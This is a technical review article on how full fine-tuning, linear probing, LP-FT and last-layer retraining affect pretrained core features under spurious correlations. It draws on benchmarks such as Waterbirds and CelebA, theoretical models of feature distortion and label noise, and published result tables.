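# How full fine-tuning on spuriously correlated data affects pretrained core features

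## Spurious cues, pretrained features and the ways to adapt a model

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but isn't what makes that answer right. A classifier that relies on one does well only while the pattern holds. For example, most ImageNet photos of a tench (a freshwater fish) also show the angler holding it, so an image classifier can identify tench by detecting anglers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) mention this case in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, along with a more worrying one in which networks for detecting pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens visible in the X-rays.

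A developer usually builds such a classifier by taking a network already trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and training it further on a smaller dataset for the new task (fine-tuning). The pretrained network often already represents the properties that matter for that task, such as the shape of a bird. If the new data contain a spurious correlation, fine-tuning may weaken that representation, or it may leave the representation intact while the model's final layer makes little use of it. The model gives the same wrong answers in both cases, but the two faults need different repairs.

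### Waterbirds

The usual test case is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all the rest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. The remaining 5% of each appear against the other type of background.

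The bird is the core feature here, a property of the input that determines the label in both training and deployment. The background is the spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, and the minority groups are those that break the correlation. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports these group sizes for the 4,795 training images:

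| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |

A classifier that uses only the background gets both large groups right and both small ones wrong, so it classifies 4,555 of 4,795 images correctly, or 95%. Because average accuracy can be this high even when a classifier uses no features of the birds, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy over all groups. For this classifier it is zero.

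Real networks fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a common image network, and measured 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst group. Their test set splits each bird type equally between the two backgrounds, because it would otherwise contain too few of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. The average weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, so misclassifying 40% of the waterbirds on land lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

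Worst-group accuracy is a reasonable standard, though it may seem too harsh, because accuracy in deployment cannot fall below it under a subpopulation shift. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, describe the underlying problem as such a shift, in which the proportions of the groups change between training and deployment while the examples within each group stay the same in kind. Accuracy in deployment is then a weighted average of the group accuracies, with weights that nobody knows in advance.

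Accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group depends on how the model is trained. With the same type of pretrained network and ordinary training, Izmailov and colleagues got 68.8% and Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9%, compared with the 60.0% above. A method that beats another paper's baseline by five points may therefore have achieved very little. Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, which most work leaves uncorrected, so 100% is not a realistic ceiling.

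### Inside the model

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor consists of all the layers that turn an input into a vector of numbers, its features. The head is the final linear layer, which turns this vector into a prediction. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the whole model as

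f(x) = v · g_B(x)

where x is the input, g_B is the feature extractor with weights B, and v is the head. Pretraining supplies the starting value of B. The head has to be new, because the new task has new labels.

The ordinary way to train is empirical risk minimization (ERM). The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and ERM adjusts the weights to make the average loss on the training data as small as possible, with no correction for groups. One can split that average by group:

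average loss = Σ (n_g / n) · L_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, n is the total, and L_g is the average loss within the group. Waterbirds on land have a weight of about 0.012 in this sum, and landbirds on land have a weight of 0.73, so training will favor the landbirds when it can't reduce the loss on both groups.

However, large networks often do not have to make this trade-off. In the 60.0% run, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but failed on new images of waterbirds on land. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this failure with logistic regression on artificial data. Each data point has one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate on a larger scale, and many coordinates of pure noise. Given enough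 noise coordinates, the classifier uses the spurious coordinate to classify the majority and the noise to fit the remaining minority points. In such cases, training accuracy does not show whether a model has learned the core feature.

### Four ways to adapt a pretrained model

Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights, both B and v, on the downstream data (the data for the new task). Linear probing keeps B frozen at its pretrained value and trains only a new head. LP-FT starts with linear probing, then does full fine-tuning from the probed head instead of a random one. Kumar and colleagues proposed LP-FT to remedy feature distortion, their term for when fine-tuning changes the pretrained features along directions present in the training data but leaves the others unchanged. All three methods use the same training set, including any bias in it.

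Last-layer retraining replaces the head of a fine-tuned model with a new one fitted on held-out data, while the feature extractor stays frozen. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) uses the term regardless of the group balance in the held-out data, which may be as uneven as in the training set. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the version that Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, requires every group to be equally represented. In their main experiments, they keep all of the smallest group in the validation set and cut the other groups down to its size. The smallest Waterbirds validation groups have 133 images each, so a balanced set has 532 images across the four groups. That is enough to fit a linear layer, though Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the head to drop irrelevant features.

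| Method | Feature extractor | Head | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Trained from its pretrained weights | Trained from a random start | Biased training set |
| Linear probing | Frozen at its pretrained weights | Trained from a random start | Biased training set |
| LP-FT | Frozen first, then trained | Probed first, then trained further | Biased training set in both steps |
| Last-layer retraining | Fine-tuned, then frozen | Discarded and fitted again | Training set, then held-out data |
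| DFR | Fine-tuned, then frozen | Discarded and fitted again | Training set, then held-out data with equal groups |

The last column matters as much as the other two because DFR needs someone to label the background of each held-out image, while the first three methods use no group labels in training. If DFR beats full fine-tuning, the better data is part of the reason. Freezing the extractor also doesn't by itself prevent reliance on the background. Holstege and colleagues show that a linear classifier on fixed features tends to favour the directions in which the data vary most, and a background can easily be one of them.

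"Linear probe" has a second meaning in this literature. Researchers also fit linear classifiers on balanced data to measure decodability, which is how accurately such a classifier can predict the core feature from a model's representation. Decodability differs from reliance, which is how far the model's own predictions depend on a given feature. For example, bird shape can be highly decodable in a model whose predictions rely mostly on the background.

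### The other benchmarks

Four datasets, including Waterbirds, have been the standard benchmarks for years. Hill and colleagues used all four in December 2025, and Jo and colleagues still tested on three of them in October 2026.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is hair colour (blond or not) and the spurious feature is gender, since 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues' fine-tuned network had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%.

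MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of negation words such as "never" in the second sentence. Izmailov and colleagues counted the training pairs with such a word and found that 76% are contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, which reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on the worst of the six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of negation.

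CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity such as a religion or a gender. Such mentions appear in 58% of toxic training comments and 38% of the rest, a weaker correlation than in the other datasets. One version of the benchmark merges all identities into a single attribute and has four groups. Another keeps eight identities separate and has 16 overlapping groups, so their scores are not comparable. On the second version, Kirichenko and colleagues measured 92.1% average accuracy and 55.6% worst-group accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning.

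Dominoes is an artificial dataset in which each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. The digit is much easier to learn than the photograph. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used an early version in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* to demonstrate simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest predictive feature and ignore harder ones. In their version, the digit and the photograph both predicted the label perfectly, so the training data gave no basis for treating either as the core feature.

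In later versions, the photograph is the core feature and the digit matches it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues used two classes and a network without pretraining. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) used all ten classes and a pretrained ResNet-50, which they tested on images with randomly paired digits. The second set-up is more informative about fine-tuning because the first has no pretrained features to lose. At 100%, the minority groups are empty, so only pretrained features, if there are any, can favour the photograph over the digit.

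### Three sources of worst-group error

A fine-tuned model may label a duck in a forest as a landbird. Izmailov and colleagues name two factors behind such errors: the quality of the core features that the extractor produces and the weight that the head gives them. In a pretrained model, the features may have been poor from the start or become poor during fine-tuning, so there are three possible sources of error.

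Pretrained features may never have contained the core information for satellite images and chest X-rays. Izmailov and colleagues point out that these images look so unlike ImageNet photographs that a model must learn the relevant features from the task's own data. The core information is much less likely to be missing for Waterbirds, because the larger edition of ImageNet has classes for many of the same bird types. A reassuring result on Waterbirds may therefore not carry over to medical images.

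Fine-tuning may have removed information about the bird's shape, either by distorting the pretrained features or because the background was enough to fit most of the training set. Or the information may have survived, but the head gives it too little weight relative to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the head.

A little arithmetic makes the question precise. Let P be the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of a linear classifier fitted on balanced data to the pretrained features. Let F be the same quantity for the fine-tuned features, and M the worst-group accuracy of the fine-tuned model with its own head. The model's error on its worst group is then

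100 − M = (100 − P) + (P − F) + (F − M)

and the three terms correspond to the three sources, in the order above. With invented values of 90 for P, 85 for F and 60 for M, the error of 40 points splits into 10 from the pretrained features, 5 from damage in fine-tuning and 25 from the head. The first term belongs to the pretrained representation and the other two to adaptation. Retraining the head can recover at most the 25 points, as long as the extractor stays as it is.

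The accuracy of the split depends on its measurements. Wrong test labels inflate the first term, as does core information that is present in the pretrained features but that no linear classifier can read. Fine-tuning may bring such information out, so the second term can be negative, which means that fine-tuning on biased data has made the core feature easier for a linear classifier to read.

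## Why updating all the weights can distort pretrained features

In that split, P − F is the accuracy lost because fine-tuning damages the features themselves. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues used a model simple enough to work through by hand to explain how such damage can arise. They studied distribution shift in general, where the test images come from a different source than the training images. They did not study spurious cues, and their explanation carries over only in part.

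### A two-layer linear model

In this model the feature extractor is a matrix B, which turns an input x with d coordinates into k features, where k is much smaller than d. The head v is a vector of k numbers, so the whole model is

f(x) = v · Bx

The task is to predict a number y, and the loss is the squared error. Kumar and colleagues assume that the correct answer has the same form, y = v⋆ · B⋆x, and that pretraining has produced an extractor B₀ close to B⋆. They count two extractors as equal if one is a rotation of the other, because the head can undo a rotation. The model therefore starts with good features, and if it ends with bad ones, fine-tuning made them worse.

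The training inputs span only some of the d dimensions. Kumar and colleagues give plausible sizes of 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and training data that span 5,000 dimensions. Many combinations of v and B then fit the training data perfectly, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts. Kumar and colleagues trace the path of training using gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

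Take a single training example and call its error r = v · Bx − y. The gradients of the squared error are

for B: 2r · v xᵀ

for v: 2r · Bx

Each row of the update v xᵀ is a multiple of the training input x, so over the whole training set, each row of B changes only by a linear combination of the training inputs. If an input u is orthogonal to all of them, then xᵀu = 0 for every training input x, and the features Bu stay as pretraining left them, however long training lasts. The features of the training inputs do change, and training fits the head to these changed features. The model then applies the same head to the unchanged features of u.

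This would do little harm if B barely moved. But the head and the extractor can't move independently. Their gradients share the factor r, and when one works out the rates of change, v vᵀ and B Bᵀ turn out to change at the same rate. So throughout training,

v vᵀ − B Bᵀ = constant

With a single feature, v² − |B|² never changes during fine-tuning, so the head v can grow only if the extractor B grows as well. A new head normally starts at zero or at random values, usually far from where it needs to be. As the head changes, the extractor has to change too, but it can change only in directions spanned by the training inputs. Linear probing avoids this distortion by holding B fixed. If the pretrained features are perfect and the training data are enough to determine the head, probing finds the right head and makes no error on any input.

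### An example with one core and one spurious coordinate

The same model can describe a toy version of Waterbirds, which Kumar and colleagues did not run. Each input has a core coordinate and a spurious coordinate, both equal to 1 or −1, and the target is the core coordinate. In training the two coordinates always agree, so the only examples are (1, 1) with target 1 and (−1, −1) with target −1. A linear model that fits one also fits the other, so the first is enough to train on. The pretrained extractor has one feature, B = (1, 0), which depends only on the core coordinate. The head starts at 0.

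Linear probing raises the head from 0 to 1, which makes the output on (1, 1) equal to 1. The resulting predictor, vB = (1, 0), is correct on every input.

Fine-tuning moves B too, but only along (1, 1), so B = (1 + a, a) for some number a. The balance v² − |B|² starts at 0 − 1 = −1 and stays there, which gives v² = 2a + 2a². Training ends when the output on (1, 1) reaches 1, which gives v(1 + 2a) = 1. Solving the two equations gives v = 0.707 and a = 0.207, so the extractor ends at B = (1.207, 0.207) and the predictor at (0.854, 0.146).

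This predictor still fits the training point exactly, but it outputs 0.707 instead of 1 on the minority input (1, −1). Fine-tuning increases the training point's feature from 1 to 1.414, so a head of 0.707 is enough to fit it. The minority input's feature stays at 1 because (1, −1) is orthogonal to (1, 1), so a correct output there would require a head of 1.

On balanced data, where the two coordinates are independent, the mean squared error is 0.043. Refitting the head on balanced data raises the head's weight to 0.805 and lowers the error to 0.029. No other head can do better with this feature, because the feature now contains some of the spurious coordinate and a head can only rescale the mixture. Using squared error instead of accuracy in the three-way split attributes none of the error to the pretrained feature, two thirds to damage to the feature, and one third to the head.

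Distortion that increases squared error may not reduce classification accuracy. If the sign of the output decides the class, the fine-tuned model classifies all four possible inputs correctly, so its worst-group accuracy is 100%. In their talk slides, Kumar and colleagues list classification and deep non-linear networks as open questions for the theory.

### What the lower bound contains

Theorem 3.3 in the paper covers any number of features. It sets a minimum for the error on shifted test data, L_ood:

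√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| σ_min(Σ) | How much the test data vary in the direction where they vary least | 1 |
| cos θ_max | How strongly the pretrained features respond to directions absent from training, taken for the combination of features that responds least | 0.707 |
| k | Number of features | 1 |
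| φ² | Gap between the starting head v₀ and the right head, measured as the absolute value of (v₀ · v⋆)² − (v⋆ · v⋆)² | 1 |
| ‖w⋆‖ | Length of the true predictor, w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ | 1 |
| ε | Distance of the pretrained features from the true ones | 0 |

With these values, the right-hand side is 0.177. The actual root error after fine-tuning is 0.207 (the square root of 0.043), so the bound is fairly tight here.

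On directions absent from training, the features keep their pretrained values, so the model can be accurate there only if its head comes close to v⋆. A head that starts far from v⋆ must change a lot to get there, and the balance forces the extractor to change with it. That change spoils the output on the directions that the training data do cover. The model therefore gets some inputs wrong whether or not its head gets close to v⋆. The proof holds at every moment of training, so stopping early does not prevent these errors.

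The angle term in the theorem is zero if some combination of the pretrained features responds only to directions present in the training data, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. The gap φ depends on the starting head, which is why LP-FT includes a probing step.

The sign of ε looks odd because worse pretrained features lower the minimum instead of raising it. Errors in the pretrained features could cancel the errors that fine-tuning adds. Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely but could not rule it out.

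Fine-tuning can still outperform probing. When the pretrained features are imperfect, fine-tuning can adjust them until a head fits the training data exactly, which no head on the frozen features can do. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, fine-tuning then has lower error on new data from the training distribution.

### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether real networks show the same pattern, training on six datasets and evaluating on ten shifted ones. They used a CLIP vision transformer, pretrained on images paired with text, for ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 with one of several kinds of pretraining for the other datasets. They chose learning rates and stopping points by accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution rather than on the shifted data.

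On new data from the training distributions, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and linear probing 82.9%. On the shifted data the order reversed:

| Training data and shifted test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on similar photos from STL | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on its near-copy CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30, tested on new subtypes of each class | 60.7 | 63.2 |
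| Living-17, tested on new subtypes of each animal | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet sketches, tested on photos, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet, tested on its near-copy ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet, tested on artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet, tested on sketches | 40.5 | 46.4 |
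| ImageNet, tested on deliberately hard photos (ImageNet-A) | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| **Average** | **59.3** | **66.2** |

Three rows account for much of the average gap of seven points. DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A have gaps of 18 to 24 points, while the median over all ten rows is about 4.5. All three used CLIP, whose pretraining data include both photographs and sketch-like images. These large gaps fit the theory, which requires good pretrained features, but a developer with a weaker pretrained model shouldn't expect gaps of that size.

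Kumar and colleagues tested that requirement. On Living-17, they swapped their pretrained network for one from an older method, MoCo-v1, that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Fine-tuning then reached 71% on the shifted data and probing only 66%, so probing lost its advantage. The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators tried to replicate the original datasets as closely as possible.

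The early-stopping test examines a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning overfits the training distribution and would do fine if stopped in time. Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning by accuracy on the shifted data, which a developer normally can't do, and chose the regularization for probing the same way. Accuracy rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for probing, so better timing closes little of the gap. The satellite images were an exception, where fine-tuning overtook probing by 40.2% to 37.1%.

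They also measured how far fine-tuning moves the features of each image. On Living-17, the average distance between the features before and after was 0.0188 for images from the training distribution and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The features of shifted images moved less on four of the five datasets they measured. The exception was again the satellite images, at 0.0487 for the training distribution and 0.0562 for shifted images. The direction of the effect mostly agrees with the theory, but the difference is much smaller than in the linear model, where the features of inputs orthogonal to the training data do not move at all. In the real network, the features of shifted Living-17 images moved 89% as far as those of images from the training distribution.

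Distances are weak evidence of damage. If fine-tuning only rotated the feature space, every feature vector might move a long way, but a refitted head would still recover everything. Conversely, *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) describes interventions on a network's activations that preserve all the distances between them but change how the rest of the network behaves. The refitted head in the two-coordinate example is a better test because it measures how well the features can be decoded.

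### Rare groups are not new domains

None of the ten shifts is a group benchmark, and none was designed so that a single cue predicts the label in 95% of training images but not at test time. In Living-17, for instance, the training images of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the test images show brown bears and polar bears, which are absent from the training set. The Waterbirds training set does include waterbirds on land, though they are rare.

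A perfect correlation and a 99% correlation are very different cases for the theorem, which requires that the training data lack some directions. In the two-coordinate example, the missing direction is (1, −1), the direction of the minority group. Adding one minority example with target 1 supplies it. The only linear predictor that fits both points is then (1, 0), so once fine-tuning reaches zero training loss, the model makes no errors on any input.

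In practice, a rare group's examples protect the pretrained features less completely. The group has little weight in the average loss, so its error shrinks slowly, and training may end before the error is gone. Images also have far more than two dimensions, so the 56 training images of waterbirds on land can't cover all the ways such pictures vary, and a new one will have components in directions that no training image had. Kumar and colleagues point out in their slides that the bound also applies without any distribution shift if there are very few training examples. A small group comes close to that case.

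Earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite found that probing can beat fine-tuning on ordinary test data when examples are scarce, but that fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. By that standard, 56 images might be enough for fine-tuning to do better, but the comparison is loose because those experiments had no spurious cue that fits most of the class.

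Newer theory suggests that fine-tuning can damage pretrained features even when its data cover every direction in the input space. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a non-linear network with one hidden layer. The target is a sum of 21 features, of which the network has learned 20 in pretraining and must learn the last in fine-tuning. In the paper's simulation, the fine-tuning data were 4,000 random inputs in 500 dimensions, more than enough to span the space.

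Full fine-tuning still distorted the 20 old features. Boursier and Flammarion refitted the output weights on the pretraining task and measured the remaining error, so poorly fitted output weights can't explain the result. The network had about 10,500 hidden weights for 4,000 examples, and it reached almost zero training loss while its old features got worse. Training data that includes every direction therefore doesn't guarantee that old features are preserved when the network has more weights than the data can constrain. However, the simulation contains no spurious feature, because the feature that fine-tuning adds is a real part of the target.

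Boursier and Flammarion also prove that the pretrained features are preserved in the limit where the head learns much faster than the hidden layer. The head then adapts to the features almost at once, so they change little. In their simulation this nearly eliminated the distortion, whereas LP-FT only delayed it. Kumar and colleagues had tried a mild version on Living-17, with a learning rate ten times higher for the head. Accuracy on the shifted data rose from 77.7% to 80.4%, closing a little over half of the gap to linear probing, which reached 82.2%.

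A more basic problem for the transfer is that the two-coordinate example assumes an extractor that represents only the core coordinate, while a network pretrained on ImageNet can represent backgrounds as well as birds. Suppose the extractor has two features, one for each coordinate, and the head again starts at zero. The single training point (1, 1) doesn't favor either feature, so linear probing and fine-tuning both end at (0.5, 0.5). The minority input (1, −1) then gets an output of 0, and the mean squared error on balanced data is 0.5, nearly twelve times the earlier 0.043. Refitting the head removes all of this error, so fine-tuning does no lasting damage in this version, and probing has no advantage over it.

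Kumar and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the training data cover more directions than there are features, which is enough to determine the head. On spuriously correlated data, that assumption may technically hold while the data still barely determine the head, because only a few minority examples distinguish the bird from the background. Their theory explains how fine-tuning can distort a good feature, but it explains much less about how a model comes to rely on one feature over another when both fit the data.

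### Which pretrained features fine-tuning reuses

A separate line of theory examines which features a fine-tuned network uses. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, analyzed diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own hidden weight and output weight, whose product is the coordinate's coefficient. Features in such a network can grow or shrink but can't mix, so the distortion in the two-coordinate example can't occur.

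Lippl and Lindsey show that, among all the coefficients that fit the fine-tuning data, training finds those with the lowest total penalty, where each coordinate's penalty depends on its coefficient after pretraining. The penalty is low for coordinates with large pretrained coefficients, so the network tends to reuse them. For coordinates that pretraining left near zero, the penalty is higher and grows in proportion to the size of the new coefficient, which favors sparse solutions that use few new coordinates.

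*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a much wider range of starting weights. It identifies three extreme regimes, each with its own drawback, that affect a spurious feature quite differently. To illustrate, suppose the training input is (1, 2) with target 1, so the spurious coordinate is twice as large as the core one. Suppose also that pretraining left a coefficient of 1 on the core coordinate and 0.1 on the spurious one. The minority input is (1, −2), also with target 1.

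| Regime | Cost to minimize | Core and spurious coefficients | Output on minority input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse with little adaptation | Sum of squared coefficients, each divided by the size of its pretrained value | 0.71 and 0.14 | 0.43 |
| No influence of pretraining, many features | Sum of squared coefficients | 0.20 and 0.40 | −0.60 |
| No influence of pretraining, few features | Sum of absolute coefficients | 0 and 0.50 | −1.00 |

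All three solutions fit the training point exactly. Only the network that reuses its pretrained features gives the minority input an output with the correct sign, because pretraining favored the core coordinate by ten to one. If the pretrained coefficients were swapped, reusing them would produce an output of −0.95 for that input. A bias toward pretrained features helps the minority group only if pretraining emphasized the core feature over the spurious one, and ImageNet pretraining does not guarantee that for an arbitrary task.

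Between these extremes, a network can combine some reuse with some sparsity by relying on a small subset of its pretrained features. Lippl and Lindsey call this nested feature selection. It seems right for Waterbirds, where a good classifier would keep the bird features and drop the background features. Anguita and colleagues find that it does best when the new task depends on only a subset of the pretrained features, while plain reuse does best when the task depends on all of them. But a network can't be biased toward both reuse and sparsity at full strength. Lippl and Lindsey proved an exact trade-off between the two for very small starting weights, and Anguita and colleagues showed that other starting weights can weaken both at once.

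The starting weights determine which regime applies. In the theory of Anguita and colleagues, large weights before pretraining or a large new head push the network toward not using what it learned. Smaller weights in the early layers than in the later ones make the network sparser and more likely to change its features. They tested this on a ResNet-18 pretrained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned on the remaining two, with fifty random choices of the two classes. Shrinking the early layers' weights before pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and enlarging all the weights reduced it.

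Lippl and Lindsey had used the same kind of task but shrunk the weights after pretraining. This helped a ResNet-18, but a vision transformer got worse whether they shrank or enlarged its weights, and measurements of its features suggested that it was already close to nested feature selection. So no single setting suits every architecture. Neither group included a known spurious cue, and both tested these networks on images from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, so the gains in accuracy may not come from core features.

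## When biased labels make the network drop core features

In the two-coordinate example, one minority example was enough to stop the final predictor from relying on the spurious coordinate, because the core coordinate always matched the label. Real labels are noisier, and if the core feature sometimes disagrees with the label, a predictor can lower its training error by also using the spurious feature, however much data it has. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) analyzed how this affects the features and when a new head can undo the effect.

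Ye and colleagues predict that ERM keeps the core features when core noise is well below spurious noise and loses them when core noise is above spurious noise. Core noise is how imperfectly the core feature determines the label, and spurious noise is how imperfectly the spurious feature tracks the label. On Waterbirds, the spurious noise is 5%, the share of training images whose background contradicts the label.

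### How noise divides the weight

The simplest version of their model has one core feature c and one spurious feature s:

label: y = c + e_core

spurious feature in training: s = y + e_spu

spurious feature in deployment: s = e_spu

The two noise terms are independent, with mean zero and standard deviations η_core and η_spu. The spurious feature follows the label during training, including any error in the label, but is pure noise in deployment.

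Suppose a linear predictor puts weight α on c. Its best weight on s is then 1 − α, because c itself cancels out of the training error and only noise remains:

prediction − y = (1 − α) · e_spu − α · e_core

The mean squared error is α² η_core² + (1 − α)² η_spu², which is smallest at

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

The core feature's share of the weight equals the spurious variance divided by the total noise variance. This is the usual rule for averaging two noisy measurements, and it stays right as long as the spurious correlation lasts. Ye and colleagues prove the same result for many core and spurious inputs, using a two-layer linear network and unlimited training data. Unlike the distortion Kumar and colleagues describe, this effect doesn't require directions that are missing from the training data.

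The table covers noise levels of 0.1 and 0.3 in both orders, assuming that the core feature has a variance of 1 and that the extractor can represent only one feature, the mixture αc + (1 − α)s.

| | Core noise 0.1, spurious noise 0.3 | Core noise 0.3, spurious noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weight on the core feature | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mean squared error in training | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Error in deployment, trained head | 0.021 | 0.908 |
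| Error in deployment, refitted head | 0.011 | 0.538 |
| Lowest possible error in deployment | 0.010 | 0.090 |

The two networks fit their training data equally well. In the second case, refitting the head lowers the error by 0.37 but leaves it 0.45 above the minimum. If the pretrained extractor had represented the core feature on its own, damage to the features would account for that remaining 0.45, which is more than half of the avoidable error.

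### Refitting the head on a mixed feature

As in the two-coordinate example, the head can only rescale the mixture. In the table's second case, the mixture contains the core feature at a tenth of its size, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.09. Multiplying by 10 would restore the core feature but raise the noise to 0.9, almost as large as the core feature. The best compromise is a factor of about 5.5, which recovers just over half of the core feature. In the first case, a factor of 1.11 is enough, so the noise barely grows.

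Ye and colleagues prove two general bounds on the error after last-layer retraining. When core noise is below spurious noise, and after long enough training,

error ≤ (1 + η_core² / η_spu²) × lowest possible error

The factor is 1.11 in the first case, and it is always less than 2 under this condition. When core noise is above spurious noise,

error ≥ (1 + κ · η_core² / (2η_spu²)) × lowest possible error

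where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ near 1, the error grows with the ratio of the two noise variances.

Much of the argument depends on κ, which is close to zero if some combination of the learned features responds almost only to the spurious input. The head can then use that combination to subtract the cue from the mixture. The proof assumes that no combination responds to the spurious input alone. This assumption is safe for the theory's random starting weights but less safe for a pretrained network, which may have separate features for birds and backgrounds. The theorem therefore shows that a network will lose core information if it mixes core and spurious features, but not that a pretrained network will mix them.

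Using a weak core feature also incurs a larger penalty, because training usually penalizes the squares of the head's weights. Holstege and colleagues show that the penalty for a given effect on the output is inversely proportional to the variance of the direction the head uses. A core direction with a hundredth of the background's variance therefore incurs a hundred times the penalty. Whitening, which rescales the features so that all directions have equal variance, removes this difference. When Holstege and colleagues added it to DFR, worst-group accuracy improved on Waterbirds but didn't change significantly on CelebA or MultiNLI. Whitening can't separate a core feature from a cue that shares its direction, since it rescales both together.

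### The same head before and after fine-tuning

To test the prediction, Ye and colleagues fitted the same kind of head twice, once on a fine-tuned network's features and once on the pretrained features. They added noise by flipping labels in both the training set and the held-out data for the head, but kept the test labels clean.

In their Dominoes task, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet had to tell cars from trucks, with the digits 0 and 1 as the spurious feature. They flipped between 0% and 20% of the photo labels (core noise) and, separately, between 0% and 20% of the digit labels (spurious noise), then joined photos and digits whose labels matched after the flips. Across the 25 combinations of noise levels, fine-tuning changed the refitted head's accuracy by anywhere from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. Fine-tuning helped when core noise was lower than spurious noise and hurt when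 it was higher.

On Waterbirds and CelebA they used a ResNet-50 and varied only the core noise. The spurious noise stayed at 5% on Waterbirds and about 6% on CelebA. These are the worst-group accuracies after refitting the head:

| Core noise | Waterbirds, pretrained | Waterbirds, fine-tuned | Change | CelebA, pretrained | CelebA, fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2 | 95.0 | +1.8 | 92.5 | 95.0 | +2.5 |
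| 2% | 92.9 | 93.6 | +0.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | +2.7 |
| 4% | 92.6 | 92.8 | +0.2 | 92.0 | 94.5 | +2.5 |
| 6% | 93.0 | 90.8 | −2.2 | 92.2 | 94.3 | +2.1 |
| 8% | 92.7 | 88.5 | −4.2 | 92.3 | 93.7 | +1.4 |
| 10% | 93.1 | 87.6 | −5.5 | 91.9 | 92.4 | +0.5 |

The pretrained Waterbirds features score about 93% at every noise level, even though the labels used to fit their head also get noisier. The fine-tuned features' fall from 95.0% to 87.6% must therefore come mainly from how fine-tuning changed them. Fine-tuning starts to lower the score at a noise level between 4% and 6%, around the spurious noise of 5%.

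CelebA fits the theory less well. The benefit of fine-tuning shrinks as core noise rises, but it is still positive at 10%, well above the spurious noise level. The theorems don't determine the core noise level at which fine-tuning should start to hurt, because they compare the fine-tuned features with the best possible ones, not the pretrained ones. If the pretrained features leave more room for improvement, fine-tuning can lose some core information and still improve on them overall. That may be what happened on CelebA, where fine-tuning gained more to begin with.

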